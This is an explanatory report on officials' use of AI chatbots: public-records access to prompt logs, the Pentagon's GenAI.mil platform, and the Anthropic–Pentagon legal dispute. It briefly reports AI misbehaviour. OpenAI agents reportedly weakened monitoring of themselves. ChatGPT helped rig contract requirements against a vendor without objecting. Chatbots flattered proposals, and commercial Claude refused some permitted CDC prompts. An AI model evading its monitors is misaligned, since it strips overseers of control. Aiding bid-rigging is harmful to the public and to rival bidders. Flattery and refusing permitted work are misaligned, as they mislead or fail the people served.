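The logs are also somewhat reassuring, because staff caught many of the mistakes. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that does not exist. When an Everett employee asked it for the themes in 29 public comments on the city's plan, it reported significant concern about rapid development. The employee had read the comments, thought they generally supported more housing, and challenged the answer.

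Before releasing the logs, records officers blacked out some passages, including details of an open police case and computer code for tracking homeless encampments. City employees had already given the redacted material to OpenAI.

The request turned up no chatbot history for Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund. She told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude as mayor, but that there was no history because she had not been logged in. State law requires officials to keep most records, but Lund said that this work was "transitory" and that she now makes sure she is logged in.

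Sanford (2025) reported in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* that Everett told staff to use Microsoft Copilot and to apply for an exemption if they wanted ChatGPT. Bellingham encouraged Copilot but let staff choose. An employee had drafted its AI policy with ChatGPT's help, and seven of the ten guiding principles appear to be partly copied from the chatbot. Both cities were working on their policies before Sanford's articles appeared, so the disclosure probably did not cause these changes.

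The articles had a clearer effect in Snohomish County, where the council decided it needed an AI policy and began assembling about 40 residents to write one, according to Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*. In Seattle, logs showed that some employees had used ChatGPT without authorisation, according to OPB's *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city’s AI chatbot adoption* (2026). The city approved Copilot Chat in May 2026 and said it would block AI tools it had not fully reviewed (Andrews, *Seattle approves Copilot for city staff*, 2026).

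### A rigged contract and a three-minute ordinance

One set of Bellingham logs led to an investigation. An employee buying billing software asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would "favor" one company, VertexOne, and then asked it to tailor a requirement to exclude a rival, Origin SmartCity, "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT did this without objecting, according to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026). At least 16 of the 350 requirements in the final document match ChatGPT's output word for word. VertexOne won, although its bid was about $1 million higher than Origin's.

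Bias in procurement requirements is usually hard to prove because the requirements look like technical choices. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that such cases normally come to light through a whistleblower. In this case, the employee had stated the purpose of the requirements in a chatbot conversation.

The log is much weaker evidence that the wording decided the award. City staff had watched demonstrations and strongly preferred VertexOne before the employee asked for those requirements, and everyone on the selection committee gave it full marks in every category except cost. The city brought in an independent investigator, and the mayor expected the investigation to finish in early 2026.

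Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (November 2026) described the ChatGPT history of Lee Spell, who manages Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. The history covers 1,974 sessions on a free account over almost three years, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). ChatGPT drafted whole ordinances, some in sessions as short as three minutes. It wrote an anti-discrimination policy from one prompt, and the policy passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Nobody told the council before it voted that ChatGPT had written these texts.

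Spell says that a person reviews every ordinance. The short sessions do not disprove this, because he could have read a draft after closing the chat. But they make it important to know what the reviewers did, since the reviewers changed almost nothing in the anti-discrimination policy.

Kingsland also passed a data center ordinance without a public hearing. Spell then asked ChatGPT to reword an email so it would not sound as if the city had broken the law, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The request shows that the city's manager saw how the email might read, but it does not establish that the city broke the law.

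### Leaders whose chats stayed private

The public has seen a city manager's prompts but not those of leaders with much more power. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat quite often, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". He said he asked, for example, what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesperson, Tom Samuelsson, said that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that Kristersson used them for rough guidance.

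The newspaper *Aftonbladet* accused Kristersson of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned about entering sensitive information into chatbots. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said "We didn't vote for ChatGPT" and feared that relying on chatbots for simple things would lead to overconfidence in them.

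As it stands, that last objection would also apply to the prime minister's civil servants, whom Swedes don't elect either. But a civil servant can explain the advice afterwards and lose a job over it, while the log is about the only thing anyone could examine after a chatbot gives advice. Swedish law gives the public wide access to official documents but generally excludes drafts and notes that officials make for personal use, so a government could plausibly refuse to release chatbot logs on that basis.

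In October 2025 Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in Washington that "Chat and I are really close lately". *Business Insider* reported that he wanted to make better decisions at the right time, and was using AI to build models for personal decisions that affected his work and his soldiers' readiness. This is very different from asking a chatbot to choose targets, which some of the alarmed reactions implied he was doing. But "readiness" could mean anything from a training calendar to which units could fight, and we would need to see his prompts to know how much he typed in about his forces.

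By the autumn of 2026, two senior House Democrats had pressed for records of Donald Trump's chatbot use (Dille, 2026, *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*). The Presidential Records Act should cover a president's chats about government business. But Judge Bates's order does not bind Trump personally, and any chats he saves will stay closed to the public for at least five years after he leaves office.

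### Three prompts and the definition of a record

Because US records law goes by content, the same official can type something trivial and something worth keeping into one chat window.

| What the official types | Is it a federal record? | Can a British requester ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Check the spelling in this letter" | Of little or no lasting value once the letter exists | Yes, while the tool keeps it |
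| "Draft a policy on drone purchases" | Probably, once colleagues receive the draft for comment | Yes, but the department may withhold policy advice |
| "What are our options, and which is best?" | Yes, if the answer helped shape the decision | Yes, with the same exception |

The spelling check adds nothing to the letter, which the agency keeps anyway. The US National Archives lets agencies destroy short-lived records, and material used only to make a later record, once they no longer need them.

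Drafts are harder to classify. Under the National Archives' regulations, drafts and rough notes are records if an official circulates them to other employees for approval, comment or similar purposes, and if they contain unique information that helps explain a decision. Because a chatbot is not an employee, an official could get ten rounds of criticism from ChatGPT and argue that the draft had never circulated, whereas the same comments from a colleague would have to be kept.

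That argument is less convincing when an official asks a chatbot for options. Agencies have a separate duty to document how they reach important decisions, and they would normally keep an options memo from a human adviser. If an official acts on a chatbot's answer, the exchange serves the same purpose as the memo, and the agency should save it. The case for keeping the answer is weaker if the official ignores it, but the official usually decides alone whether to keep it.

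*Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, September 2026) warned that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. The rule for which interactions count as records has to be selective, because saving every spelling check would be wasteful. But it leaves out conversations in which a single official works through a problem with a chatbot, and those may matter a good deal.

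Under the UK Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, both prompts and answers fall under the Freedom of Information Act if staff use AI for work. When a request covers saved conversations, the public body must search the AI tool. It should also move official information into its own records system and set a retention period.

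The Information Commissioner's Office enforces access to records, while the National Archives in London advises departments on which records to keep. The code of practice that departments follow dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and lets them decide what to keep according to the value of the information. Requesters could obtain Kyle's question about small businesses because it still existed, but he probably would have broken no law by deleting it a week earlier.

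### What a prompt log adds to a finished memo

A memo normally gives a conclusion and the reasons for it. A prompt log can also show what the official asked, and a leading question can largely determine the answer. Kyle asked why AI adoption was "so slow" among small businesses, and ChatGPT accepted that it was slow and explained why. A minister who reads such an answer might think it confirmed a claim that came from his own question.

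The log also preserves options that the official left out. If a chatbot offers four responses to a crisis and the memo discusses two, a reader of the memo can't tell that anyone considered the others. The log also records how the model described the choice. ChatGPT praised a zoning proposal in Everett as "thoughtfully designed", but chatbots of that period praised most things, so a reader who knows the phrase came from ChatGPT can discount it.

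The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to know everything that shaped a chatbot's answer, just as it may know which people helped make a policy. The comparison supports releasing some prompts but not all of them, because governments can often withhold internal advice given by people.

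Nobody can reliably tell from the log alone whether the chatbot changed the decision. If DSIT had announced training grants for small businesses a month after Kyle's question, the log would prove that ChatGPT had suggested them, but civil servants would very likely have suggested them too. Some of Washington's city employees may only have been testing what the tool could do. Experiments can measure how far AI advice shifts people's choices on average, but to show that it changed a particular decision, an investigator would need the drafts from before and after the conversation, and preferably the official's testimony.

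An investigator cannot rely on rerunning the prompt, either, because the company may have replaced the model and chatbots vary their answers from one attempt to the next. A plain text copy like Kyle's also leaves out the service's hidden instructions and anything it had stored about the user.

### Personal accounts and deleted chats

Officials largely control which of their chats other people see. Several of the Washington logs end with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, presumably after hearing about Sanford's request. An employee can delete conversations before exporting the log. In Britain it is a crime to delete a conversation to defeat a request that has already arrived, but the law can be enforced only if someone notices the deletion.

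Deleting a chat before any request is much safer for the official, and ChatGPT users can also choose a temporary chat that never appears in their history. Someone who isn't logged in, as Lund wasn't, leaves no chats in an account to export. For US agencies, the federal appeals court's 2016 ruling on private email suggests that using a personal ChatGPT account would not by itself defeat a request, but the ruling doesn't help if nobody has kept the chat.

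For a few months in 2025, the court order in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit required OpenAI to keep deleted chats, except those from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. The order did little for people seeking government records, because freedom of information requests go to agencies, which did not have the copies. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Some officials' chats may be among them, but nobody is supposed to be able to tell whose they are.

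A prosecutor or a congressional committee would have a better chance of getting the chats than someone filing a public records request, because either can demand records from the company. They would still need to know which account the official used and ask before the company erased the chats. An agency can avoid most of these problems by giving staff a chatbot whose logs its administrators can export without the user's help.

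## GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's approved chatbot service

About 3 million Defense Department service members, civilian employees and contractors can use versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok through GenAI.mil on their government computers. They can enter sensitive documents that they aren't allowed to put into a public chatbot. But the department has not published who can read their prompts or how long it keeps them, so outsiders can't judge whether GenAI.mil keeps the records that an official channel should.

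### From Gemini to ChatGPT and Grok

The military already had chatbots before GenAI.mil, including the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, but relatively few people used them. On December 9, 2025, staff found a pop-up on their screens that read "I want YOU to use AI". In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, a senior Army official recalled colleagues wondering whether someone had hacked their computers. Pete Hegseth then sent a memorandum telling everyone to start using GenAI.mil immediately. The platform launched with a government version of Google's Gemini.

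The armed services soon made GenAI.mil their standard tool. Navy Department leaders ordered all their commands to move to it by April 30, 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026). One defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil did less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was shutting down, but a senior Army official thought Gemini was among the best models the department had provided.

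OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would join the platform. By June, it expected to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The department added ChatGPT on August 31. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. Grok arrived the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude is not on the platform because its developer, Anthropic, fell out with the department over limits on military use.

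Nearly seven months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the launch. Security testing justifies some delay, but anyone with a phone could use the public ChatGPT in the meantime, so soldiers who preferred it still had a reason to go outside official channels.

### What the user figures count

The usage figures officials have announced for GenAI.mil do not all count the same thing. In February 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced more than one million "unique users" in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, Kelley (2026) reported that the total had reached almost 1.7 million by early July. Totals like these normally include everyone who has ever logged in, even someone who tried the platform once in December and never went back.

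Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, made a much bolder claim in June, saying that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September his colleague James Mazol said that 1.7 million people "have used" the platform and that about half a million were "power users", meaning that they seem to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, 2026).

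The volume of prompts supports Mazol. By May, 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per person in five and a half months. Many people had joined late, but 1.3 million daily users would surely have sent far more.

The day after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a larger number, which it attributed to the Pentagon's top AI official. The platform cannot have had more users in one week than in its whole history, so either the two officials were counting different things or Mazol's figure of 1.7 million was out of date. The second explanation seems more likely, because 1.7 million was also the total in July, before the platform added ChatGPT and Grok.

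### Where a document goes

If a logistics officer uploads a contract file marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI) to her personal ChatGPT account to get a summary, OpenAI stores a copy and, depending on her settings, may train on it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that such storage and training was a major early worry for the Pentagon's security officials.

Files that users give ChatGPT on GenAI.mil go to a government-authorised cloud at impact level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified information. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised that data there stays in the government environment and does not train its "public or commercial models". That removes the main danger of a public chatbot. The wording would still allow OpenAI to train a government-only model on the data, though the company has not said it plans to.

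The department has loosened its rules on what staff may enter into GenAI.mil. In January the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) allowed controlled unclassified information but barred personal data, health information and anything classified. By late November staff could enter 36 categories of personal data, including Social Security numbers, biometrics, religious preference and information about children, according to the Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*. This guide for Marines relies on an authorisation supplied by one of the portal's experts.

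This makes the platform more useful for personnel work, but a breach could now hurt many more people. The new list is also confusing because it permits "medical information" while the rules still bar "protected health information", so a Marine writing up a colleague's injury has to work out which label applies.

| Question | Personal ChatGPT account | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the data go? | OpenAI's ordinary servers | A cloud authorised for sensitive government data |
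| May staff enter CUI? | No | Yes |
| Does the company train on it? | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI has promised not to train its public or commercial models on it |
| Who can read the logs? | The user and some OpenAI staff | The department has not published this |
| How long does the log last? | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | The department has not published this |

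### Logs and records

GenAI.mil saves users' past chats. The Department of War has not published who can open them, whether the AI companies' employees can, or when it deletes the chats. Staff were asking these questions in the platform's first week. The department did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions about the launch before publication, and it did not mention chat logs when it announced ChatGPT's arrival eight months later.

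Other agencies have been more open about similar services. The General Services Administration (GSA) offers civilian agencies a chatbot called USAi. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* states that each agency's administrators can see its logs for a limited period, which GSA does not specify, before the system deletes them, and that the companies behind the models cannot see prompts. The Treasury Department (2026) published a privacy assessment of its own ChatGPT service, which names the risk that employees will upload restricted information.

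The military has also been more open about data handling in the past. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) told users how the system stored their data and that its security measures were not meant to protect their privacy. DoW CIO's *DoW Component Privacy Impact Assessments*, the department's index of such documents, has no entry for the AI office or the research and engineering office, which run GenAI.mil, though an assessment could exist under another office's name. The department may have good reasons not to disclose how it monitors the platform for spies, but publishing a retention period would reveal very little to them.

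It is also unclear which records rules apply to GenAI.mil. In August 2025 the Army's chief information officer ordered the owners of Army AI systems to keep all user interactions, including prompts, as official records that the public could request. The order, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), warned that people could use AI to get around records law on a large scale. But the order predates GenAI.mil, which the Army does not own. It is also inconsistent, because it tells the same owners to work out which parts of an exchange qualify as records.

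The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* is looser. It says that using an AI system does not in itself create a federal record, and that a log of what employees typed does not become a record just because the agency keeps it. A prompt probably becomes a record if the agency saves it and someone circulates it or uses it for official business. Even then, the agency can soon destroy it if it is short-lived or "intermediary", meaning it was used to make a later record.

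An Army officer and a civilian official could therefore ask the same question on the same platform and reasonably believe that different rules applied to the answer.

### AI-drafted reports to Congress

Staff mostly use GenAI.mil for ordinary office work. In its first week, troops told DefenseScoop they were using it for award nominations, performance reviews, emails and orders. An infantry corporal used it to help write his company's standard procedures and found that it covered points he had not considered. In June the department moved GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching policy documents, onto the platform.

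Senior officials often cite a more consequential use, drafting reports to Congress. Michael described loading the papers for an annual report onto the platform and getting a draft in five hours instead of 200. In April Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a conference about a short-staffed team that owed Congress a report. He had told them to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". About a week later they told him it was their best report in five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

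Neither story is strong evidence. Michael seems to have been giving an illustration rather than a measurement, and Glassman's team was judging its own work. Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with the earlier ones. He also said there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the time AI saves.

Using AI for these reports is still reasonable. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to government auditors' figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). Glassman's department had also lost experienced staff through a resignation programme. Some of the reports are surely routine, and a clear report that arrives on time serves Congress better than a late one from an overworked office.

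But Congress orders reports partly to make officials look into things. When a weapons programme is in trouble, they spend some of those 200 hours asking its managers awkward questions and settling disagreements between offices. A model that has only the uploaded papers will miss whatever nobody wrote down. If those papers include last year's report, the model may well repeat its reassurances. Congress could then get a more readable report with less new information, and staff might no longer know the subject well enough to answer follow-up questions.

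There is no public evidence that this has happened. But in their published remarks, neither Michael nor Glassman mentioned telling Congress which reports AI had drafted. A committee that knew AI had drafted a report could ask which documents staff uploaded, which they left out and who checked the figures. It would need to ask early, because the National Archives' guidance would probably let the department treat many of the prompts as intermediary records and destroy them once the report was finished.

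### Training and checking the answers

In its launch announcement, CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the department promised free training for everyone. A week later, staff said they had received no comprehensive guide or formal training and had only been told not to upload personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he would not use the platform until someone explained exactly what it was for.

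By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about 3 percent of the 1.5 million users Michael announced the same day, and others were on a waiting list. Google also runs regular sessions with the Pentagon's AI office, and the Semper Admin Portal now lists a mandatory basic AI course for Marines. Still, most people probably started using GenAI.mil before receiving any training.

The Marine Corps warns that the tools can give inaccurate, biased or incomplete answers. It requires users to verify anything they use officially and holds them accountable for the result. At the launch, troops asked who would be to blame if an AI-written risk assessment for a rifle range missed a hazard, and under this rule it would be the user. This is the right default, but checking a document properly can take nearly as long as writing it, so people who use the platform to save time will be tempted to skim.

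Gemini can search the web and base its answers on what it finds, which the department's CDAO said "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", or invented facts. A defense official disagreed, telling DefenseScoop that drawing on web content by default was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Users can turn the feature off, but the official doubted that an average user would know to do so.

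Web search probably helps with public facts, such as the date of a treaty, but it can mislead a soldier who asks about a current regulation if the system finds an old copy. The official's complaint seems fair as a criticism of the default setting, but "catastrophic" is too strong for the emails and award nominations that make up much of the work.

The known errors are minor. One reservist found that Gemini's 60-day training plans lacked the military's standard terms and contained some "AI slop". The department has not publicly reported a data leak from GenAI.mil or an accident caused by one of its answers. That is only mildly reassuring, because the department does not publish error figures, and small mistakes such as a wrong number in a memo rarely make the news.

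Michael played down the risks in June, saying, "The same rules apply to your web browser". Both tools do need rules on what staff may look up, but a chatbot can also write the rifle range's risk assessment. A person who has to write it from search results is more likely to notice when something is missing.

### Agents and who answers for them

On March 10, 2026, Google added Agent Designer, a tool that lets staff build AI agents without programming, according to *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). An agent carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. A user describes a job in ordinary words, the tool builds an agent to do it, and the user can share the agent with colleagues.

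Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and used them in 1.1 million "sessions", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A session is one person using one agent once. That is about 11 sessions per agent, but a few popular agents probably account for a large share, so many of the others may be abandoned experiments. In June the CDAO claimed "hundreds of thousands" of agents, but a few days later its chief, Cameron Stanley, said there were more than 100,000, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

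The official examples mostly involve drafting and analysis. Agents write after-action reports, estimate what an operation would require, turn images into memos and analyse financial data. The department is also testing agents that write the paperwork for approving new software, a process that can take two years. Writing that paperwork deserves more caution than writing an award nomination, because the department uses the approval process to find security flaws, including flaws in AI tools.

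Agents in general can also take actions, such as answering emails or updating software. The official examples do not make clear whether an agent on GenAI.mil may do so without a person's approval. Breaking Defense reported only that a person is supposed to review an agent's draft before submitting it.

The Marine Corps' rule that users are accountable for what they produce dates from January, before Agent Designer arrived. It works well for someone who types a question and reads the answer. But if a captain builds an agent with an outdated fuel figure in its instructions and shares it with 300 planners, each planner is accountable for their own estimate, and none can easily see the mistake. The January rules give the captain no specific duty to test the agent or warn the others. It would be sensible to also require a named owner for every shared agent who is responsible for correcting it.

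A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the agents' impact level 5 authorisation demonstrated rigorous security controls. Those controls protect information, but a secure agent can still give a wrong fuel figure. Robert Malpass, a deputy in the AI office who described himself as "on team 'Go Fast'", said a test team was also working on the agents' reliability.

Logs should help investigators work out which agent did what, but they may be incomplete. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

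### Whether a good official tool ends unofficial use

Michael's main argument for giving everyone access is that staff were already using chatbots privately, so the department only had to provide one at work. His colleagues add that the United States is in a race. Andrew Mapes, another senior official in the AI office, said the military could not wait five or ten years to adopt something new.

People inside the department have also given some of the reasons for more restraint. Stanley said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because the department lacks the computing capacity for it. He wanted staff to match the size of the model to the task. Some troops worried that colleagues would stop learning to write and communicate for themselves. Glassman did not expect everyone to use the platform, since many of the department's people are mechanics.

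None of this shows whether GenAI.mil has replaced public chatbots. An airman could summarise one sensitive memo on GenAI.mil and ask ChatGPT about another on a phone the same day, and the department's user figures would count only the use of GenAI.mil.

Some anecdotal evidence is encouraging. The infantry corporal had used only commercial models before GenAI.mil. Others told DefenseScoop that the advertising had made people aware of an official tool, and that being able to enter controlled unclassified information (CUI) helped. For people like these, a better-known and less restrictive official option probably replaced some risky uploads.

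But the same article reports that troops had been doing administrative work on public chatbots while NIPRGPT and CamoGPT were already available. At the Department of Homeland Security, Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded documents to ChatGPT although the department had its own chatbot that accepted them. In these cases, offering an official tool did not stop people from using public ones, though GenAI.mil's models may be better than the ones they ignored.

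Surveys provide little evidence of unauthorised AI use by government employees. BlackFog's survey of unapproved AI use at work was not specifically about government staff. Rogelberg cites another by WalkMe, owned by the software company SAP, in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand. This suggests that some people will avoid the official tool without looking for an unofficial one. Seattle's chat logs are better evidence, but they come from one city and do not show what employees did on accounts the city couldn't see.

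GenAI.mil also has gaps that advertising cannot fix. Marines may use it only on government equipment, so a reservist planning a drill at home, or a mechanic with a phone but no desk, may find a public chatbot much easier to use. Users may not enter health records, and people who prefer Claude cannot use it there. The inspector general found a similar gap in the department's messaging tools.

The department could measure at least part of the problem by comparing how often people on its networks visited public chatbots before and after December 2025, probably using logs it already has. That would miss personal phones, which an anonymous survey could cover. If visits had fallen sharply among office staff but not among units with few government computers, the department would know that it needed to supply more devices.

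## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

Claude is missing from GenAI.mil because Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about how the military could use it. Anthropic accepted most military uses but wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

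The lawsuits revealed how little Anthropic can see or control once Claude runs on a classified network. That weakens the department's claim that Anthropic might interfere with a military operation. It also means Anthropic could not have enforced its two limits by itself.

### How Claude reached classified networks

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that neither side disputes. U.S. intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. That November, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data company whose software the military uses widely. In March 2025, the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through partners' platforms.

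Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar ones that summer.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

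Claude Gov also has weaker monitoring than the commercial service, which can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes block it. Claude Gov only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot read. Agencies can have good reasons to want fewer restrictions. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

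### Reported use in Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the military had used Claude through Palantir in the operation. The public does not know what Claude did. It could have summarised intelligence or helped with planning, and no public evidence shows that it controlled a weapon.

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, later told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation during a conversation with a military software vendor. Press accounts linked the conversation to Palantir and the Maduro raid. The Northern District of California could not tell whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities or about the legality or morality of the operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done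 to stop the use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

The *Journal* also reported that US Central Command used Claude during the strikes on Iran that began on February 28, including to assess intelligence and identify targets. The day before the strikes began, Donald Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude but given the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

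These reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, Claude was already helping with decisions about whom to attack. Anthropic's terms allowed this as long as people made the decisions. An analyst who approves a long list of suggested targets in a few minutes might formally meet that condition without exercising much judgment.

### From contract talks to a ban

The negotiations began in the autumn of 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4.

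On January 9 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. This requirement left Michael little room to accept Anthropic's two exclusions, even if he had wanted to.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk to national security and shut it out of government work, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

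Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from selling Anthropic computing power. The government later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

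Michael wrote a four-page justification on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic received the designation the same day. A negotiator can reasonably keep talking after his boss imposes a penalty, but the email makes it harder to believe that Michael meant what he had written two days earlier, that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security.

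Within days, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Agencies with no military role, including the housing finance regulator, also stopped using Claude.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had used both section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

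| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Lin temporarily blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | The judges decline to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| August 27 | Northern District of California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The judges uphold the designation under the 2018 act by 2 to 1 |

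Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that the law targets covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, violating the Fifth.

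The department had also skipped its own safeguards. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth also had to tell Congress what less drastic measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent did not discuss any.

At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the two sides argued over whether the designation was punishment for speech. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no (Parloff, 2026).

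The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. MeriTalk reported that the court refused to suspend the designation in April, after weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested in May that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of Anthropic could justify the designation. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation a "spectacular overreach".

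The judges split the same way in the September ruling. Katsas and Rao held that the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude was a risk the 2018 act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Henderson dissented.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. But the wording does not explain why Lin found that one designation violated the Constitution while the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within both the act and the Constitution.

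On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary almost unlimited power over contractors without any evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words point to a narrower set of threats. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

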